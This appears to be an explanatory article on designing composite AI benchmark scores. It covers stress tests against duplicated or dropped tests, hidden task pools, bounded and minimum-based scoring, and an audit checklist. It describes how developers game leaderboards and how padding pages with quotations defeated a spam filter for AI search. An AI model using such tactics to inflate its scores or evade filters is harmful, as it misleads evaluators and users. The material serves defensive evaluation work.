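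A change of grader gives some idea of how much grading can affect a score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several grading checks to a single, more capable model. Most systems' index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points with no change to the model. The switch was a correction, and the new grader agreed well with human judgment. But when one model grades several tests, any error it makes can affect all of them.

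A composite score can still rise when a developer tunes a model to one kind of test. An average of the ArenaHard win rate and the MMLU score from the training experiment would rise from 45.0 to 57.9 with 70% Arena data. Including MMLU halves the gain but doesn't reverse it, because the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. Including more kinds of test works better against this tuning when specialising in one makes a model clearly worse at the others.

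Deduplication still limits the damage in one case, when a flawed test appears twice at full weight. Exploiting the flaw then counts twice in the composite score. Giving the two copies the combined weight of one test removes the extra gain, but the gain from the original test remains.

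## Designing and testing a score so that gaming pays less

Designers can't find every flaw in a composite score in advance, but they can check how easily someone could change the ranking and choose rules that make gaming less worthwhile.

### A stress test before publication

Anyone with the table of component scores can run most of this test.

1. Copy each component in turn and recalculate the weights by the published rule.
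2. Repeat with paraphrases. If the weights depend on test descriptions, reword the description. If they depend on results, reword the questions and run the systems again.
3. Drop each component in turn.
4. Raise and lower the weights, for example by 10% and then 20%.
5. Remove individual scores, as if a developer had not reported them.

After each change, the auditor records how far each system moved in the ranking and whether the leader changed. Here are the copying and dropping steps for models A and B.

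| Change | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.7 | B |
| Copy maths | 70 | 65 | A |
| Copy code or law | 60 | 67.5 | B |
| Drop maths | 50 | 70 | B |
| Drop code or law | 70 | 65 | A |

Three of the six changes put A first. When tests are equally weighted, comparing point totals is a quicker way to find such changes. B has 200 points and A has 190, so B leads by 10. Copying a test puts A first if A wins that test by more than 10 points, and dropping a test puts A first if B wins it by more than 10. On an index of nine equally weighted tests, a one-point lead in the average is a nine-point lead in total, so adding one copy of any test that the runner-up wins by more than nine points would put the runner-up ahead.

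B stays ahead when the weights change slightly. If the maths weight rises by 10% and the other two fall by 10%, maths has 37.9% of the total weight, and B still leads 66.2 to 65.2. If the changes are 20% instead, A leads 67.1 to 65.7. If the leaderboard averages whatever scores a model has, removing A's code or law result also puts A first.

The publisher could report all this in two sentences beside the score: "B leads A by 3.3 points. A would lead if maths counted twice or if code or law were missing, but not if the weights changed by 10%." For a longer leaderboard, the publisher should report the number of trials that changed the leader, the largest change in any system's rank and the share of systems that moved many places. A rank correlation alone isn't enough, because it can hide large moves by individual systems.

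Copying a test adds no information, so any change in the result shows a weakness in the rule. The result should change, however, when a test that measures something distinct is dropped, because that removes information.

Auditors should set their pass marks before they see the results and hold back some data for a final check. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) put several versions of a score for web pages through five pass-or-fail checks. One version passed all five on the pages used for selection, then failed two on the held-back pages. They also found a bug in their check for keyword stuffing, the practice of filling a page with repeated search terms. Their code put a space between all the letters, so for a while they were testing the score against strings of single letters.

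### Why hidden tasks weaken the incentive to specialise

A ranking can pass the stress test and still reward developers for training on the listed subjects and neglecting everything else. Truong and colleagues propose hiding which tasks will count. In their simplest design, the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection and scores each model on that task alone. The developer must choose a model before the draw, so it does best by choosing the one with the highest expected score, given what it believes the evaluator might ask.

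The developer from the previous section has enough effort left to gain either 10 points in law or 20 in medicine. If the composite is a published average of maths, code and law, work on medicine doesn't raise the score. Suppose instead that the tasks are private, and the developer thinks there is a chance p of a medicine task and splits the remaining probability equally among maths, code and law. Work on medicine then raises the expected score by 20p, and work on law raises it by 10(1 − p)/3. Medicine is the better choice if p is above 1/7, or about 14%, even if the evaluator has no medicine task.

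The incentive to train broadly comes from the developer's uncertainty about what the test contains. If the developer knows that the collection holds equal numbers of maths, code and law tasks, the expected score on a random task is the plain average of the scores in those three subjects, and improving at medicine again adds nothing to it. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise attributes the failure of published benchmarks to their transparency. A fixed test can also encourage broad training, as long as it stays secret.

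Drawing tests at random doesn't correct for duplicates either. If the list includes maths twice, code once and law once, and each entry is equally likely to be drawn, maths comes up half the time. The private collection therefore needs the same deduplication as a public one.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society loses when a developer builds the model that suits its own beliefs:

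loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ gives the real importance of each task, and π gives the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. B is the largest possible gap between any two models on one task. If π matches μ, the loss is zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly as developers' beliefs become less accurate. Suppose maths, code, law and medicine matter equally, but the developer is sure that medicine won't come up and gives the other three a third each. TV is then 0.25 and the limit is B, which is already the maximum possible loss. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always possible to measure developers' beliefs, so an evaluator may not know whether the guarantee is informative in a given case.

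### Leaked tasks and noisy scores

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator drew one of the three subjects for A and B, A would come first a third of the time. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. But in the model used by Truong and colleagues, developers see the tasks after each round and learn what the evaluator tends to ask. If a developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the limit on the loss after t rounds is

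4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. If σ is 30 points, a score based on 10 tasks has a standard error of 9.5 points, and one based on 40 tasks has a standard error of 4.7. Halving the noise takes four times as many tasks, so developers also see tasks four times as fast. Stanford AIMS Lab estimates that separating two models that differ by Δ takes at least 4σ²/Δ² tasks. For A and B, that is 324.

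Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kinds makes memorised answers useless, but it also gives developers more evidence of which kinds the evaluator favours. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use user reports of failures and regular audits to find the kinds of task they have missed, and then add them. Once these are added, what developers had learned about the evaluator's preferences is out of date.

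They tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. They used the results of 48 models on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills. The simulation had a pool of 400 questions, but its evaluator knew of only four of the skills, and so only of the 90 questions that depend on none of the other four. Simulated developers had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

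When the evaluator published its tasks, developers concentrated on the skills the evaluator knew about, and publishing more tasks didn't help. When it kept the tasks private, developers who knew of all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result for society, while those who knew of fewer skills did less well. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, and it grew faster when each round used more tasks. If the evaluator did correct them, the loss rose at first and then fell.

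Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With slow corrections, it gave about 10 when the best number in the simulation was 3, and with faster corrections, it gave about 12 when the best was 34. The second error mattered less because a wide range of numbers did almost equally well. Only the skill profiles of the questions came from real data, so the experiment can't show whether real developers would train more broadly for a private test.

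### Limiting what one component can add

Hidden tasks are meant to change what developers train for, while bounds limit how much a single inflated measure can raise a composite score. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds in STEMBENCH, a set of twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. When a problem's score combines several measures, each is restricted to between 0 and 1 before averaging. A measure with a weight of 20% can then add at most 0.2 to the problem's score, however extreme its raw value.

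Limiting how much each measure can add to the score mainly helps with measures like speed-ups, which have no natural maximum, because percentages are already bounded. Duplicates weaken the limit, because two copies of a measure can add twice as much as one, so the designer still needs to fix the total weight of each group of related measures.

STEMBENCH also makes some measures depend on others. In two problems, the model has to work out physical conditions on the Sun from its light. One measure, R, reflects how well the model recovers the right conditions, and another, F, how well those conditions reproduce the observed light. A model could do well on F with the wrong physics, so F enters the score as

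√(R × F)

If R is 0.1 and F is 0.9, this gives 0.3, while their average would be 0.5. If R is zero, F earns nothing.

Avanesyan and colleagues replaced one neuroscience problem with three separate problems. The original combined three different tasks into one weighted score, so a high score on one task could hide a failure on another.

### Scoring by the weakest signal

Taking the minimum goes further than bounding each component, because a strong result can't make up for a weak one. Exact copies don't affect a minimum, but noisy near-duplicates lower it. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, suggests averaging measurements of the same thing and then taking the minimum across measures that fail in different ways. With ten reworded maths tests, B's maths average would stay close to 60, while its lowest result would be about 55. Within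 a family, Prost uses the minimum only for measures that catch different kinds of cheating.

Prost's main theorem concerns an attacker with several gaming actions. Each action raises some signals, may lower others, and has a cost in points. The attacker wants to maximise

(lowest signal after gaming) − (total cost of gaming)

If effects and costs grow in proportion to how much the attacker does, there are two possibilities. Some mix of actions may raise every signal by more than the mix costs, in which case the gain has no limit in the model. If no such mix exists, the gain is at most

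(highest honest signal) − (lowest honest signal)

Without gaming, A's scores run from 50 to 90, so A's developer could gain up to 40 points. B's run from 60 to 70, so B's developer could gain at most 10. The developer of a system that scored the same on every test would gain nothing.

Suppose that tuning a model to the format of the code or law tests adds a point there, takes a point off maths and has no other effect. A's developer can even out the three scores at 63.3, which raises A's minimum from 50 to 63.3 and puts it ahead of B, at 60. B's developer gains nothing, because maths is already B's weakest subject. The plain average would not change, since each point gained is offset by a point lost. But if the tuning gained three points for each one lost, A's average could reach 85.6 by the time code and law reached 100, while its minimum could rise no higher than 74. An average is safe only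 if the designer chooses the right weights for the tricks that exist, whereas the minimum limits the gain without that knowledge, as long as no trick raises every score.

That condition is a serious obstacle in AI evaluation. If AI graders mark every test, the minimum does not protect against the grader-pleasing style described earlier. It also does not protect against training on the material behind all the tests. The theorem also assumes that tests share a scale and that effects are proportional, but benchmark scores flatten out near 100%. Prost proves a version without proportional effects, but it covers only small amounts of gaming. The minimum helps most where tuning to one test makes a model worse at another.

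Prost's simulations concern researchers on an open publishing network, where cheats can create fake accounts. The score is the minimum of a measure of merit and several checks for suspicious patterns. A newcomer with one good paper who added 20 fake endorsements rose 15 percentile points under an average of these measures and fell 60 under the minimum. Small attacks still worked under the minimum, such as publishing five computer-generated papers, which raised accounts by 1 to 3 points. All the simulated attacks failed under the geometric mean, and Prost doesn't claim that the minimum is the better rule. The attackers followed fixed plans that didn't adapt to the scoring rule.

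### A "manipulation-resistant" score under attack

Bajemon and Rochet tested their page score against deliberate attacks. It rates web pages from 0 to 100 and is meant to work as a quality filter for AI search. It combines eleven text features, such as the density of quotations and statistics, after converting each feature u with

100 × √(u/100)

The square root gives diminishing returns. If a feature starts at zero, adding eight times as many quotations can earn at most √8 (about 2.8) times as many points.

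The study edited 500 pages and compared each edit with neutral filler of the same length. The table shows the effect of adding more of what the score rewards.

| Added material | Gain from one dose | Gain from eight doses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Statistics | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Citations of sources | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Adding eight doses of all three gained 4.5 points. The attacker's gain was therefore limited, and adding too many doses reduced it. The limit of about 6 points was measured, since the proof covers only how the gain grows with the dose. That limit is larger than B's lead over A. Bajemon and Rochet do not establish how many places such a gain would add on a real leaderboard.

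Detection was much worse. A filter flagged pages with low scores, using a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pages. It caught half the pages with heavy keyword stuffing but none of the pages in the table's eight-dose attacks, because those attacks raise the score. Adding quotations to the stuffed pages cut the detection rate from 49.8% to 0.2%. The score also failed to detect three kinds of spam that played no part in its design, while a simple count of repeated words caught two of them fairly well.

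Two of the score's features overlap, since information density is 70% word entropy, and the two correlate at 0.94. Together they give word entropy about 42% of the weight. Bajemon and Rochet disclose this and find that merging the features makes little difference to their results. They test for duplication by copying a page's text, not the score's components. Diminishing returns wouldn't stop copied components from changing the ranking. With the square root applied to each test, B leads A by 81.6 to 78.8, but adding one copy of the maths test still puts A ahead, 82.8 to 80.6.

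Bajemon and Rochet work for TW3 Partners, the company behind the score. They report these failures themselves and recommend using separate spam detectors alongside the score. They also found that adding quotations, statistics or citations, which the score still rewards, no longer made ten current families of AI models more likely to cite a page.

### What the defences cost

Outsiders can't check private tasks for wrong answers or overlaps. The repeats in MMStar were found because its sources were public. As a compromise, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests that the evaluator publish a precise description of the ability and some practice tests, but keep the real test private. If a model does much worse on the private test than its public results predict, its developer may have trained for the public tests, or the two kinds of test may measure different things. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the design aspirational.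 Outsiders also need some assurance that the evaluator treats every developer alike, such as a log that an independent auditor can check.

Finding and adding new kinds of task takes work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, the public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Frequent changes to the tasks also make it harder to compare scores from year to year.

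Diminishing returns reduce the credit for honest progress as well as for gaming, so a specialist gets less credit for becoming excellent. Under the square-root rule, improving a feature from 25 to 100 earns the same 50 points as improving it from 0 to 25.

The minimum is harsher still. Raising A's maths score from 90 to 100 would not change its composite score, although it would help a customer who only needs maths. In Prost's simulations, the minimum correlated at 0.51 with the real quality of honest researchers, compared with 0.57 for the geometric mean and 0.62 for the ordinary average. The checks also lowered about 5% of honest accounts by at least 10 percentile points. Accounts with unusual but legitimate habits were nearly three times as likely as typical ones to drop that far. A leaderboard with similar checks should let developers appeal, and should publish the component scores so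 that readers can see whether a low total reflects one weakness or many.

### A checklist for judging a published composite

- List the components and their weights. Add up the weight of any group that shares questions, a skill or a grader.
- Compare the leader's total lead with its largest wins and losses on single tests. Could one copied or missing test reverse the order?
- Find out what happens to the weights when someone adds a test, a new edition or a category.
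- Check that every system took every test under the same conditions, and how the rule treats missing scores.
- Ask how many variants each developer tried, and whether the ranked model is the one that people can use.
- Compare the gaps between systems with the margin of error.
- If the tasks are private, find out who has checked them for errors and overlaps.
- If the publisher calls the score robust, find out which attacks it faced and whether a plain average would have passed the same test.
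- Read the component scores that matter for the intended use before relying on the total.
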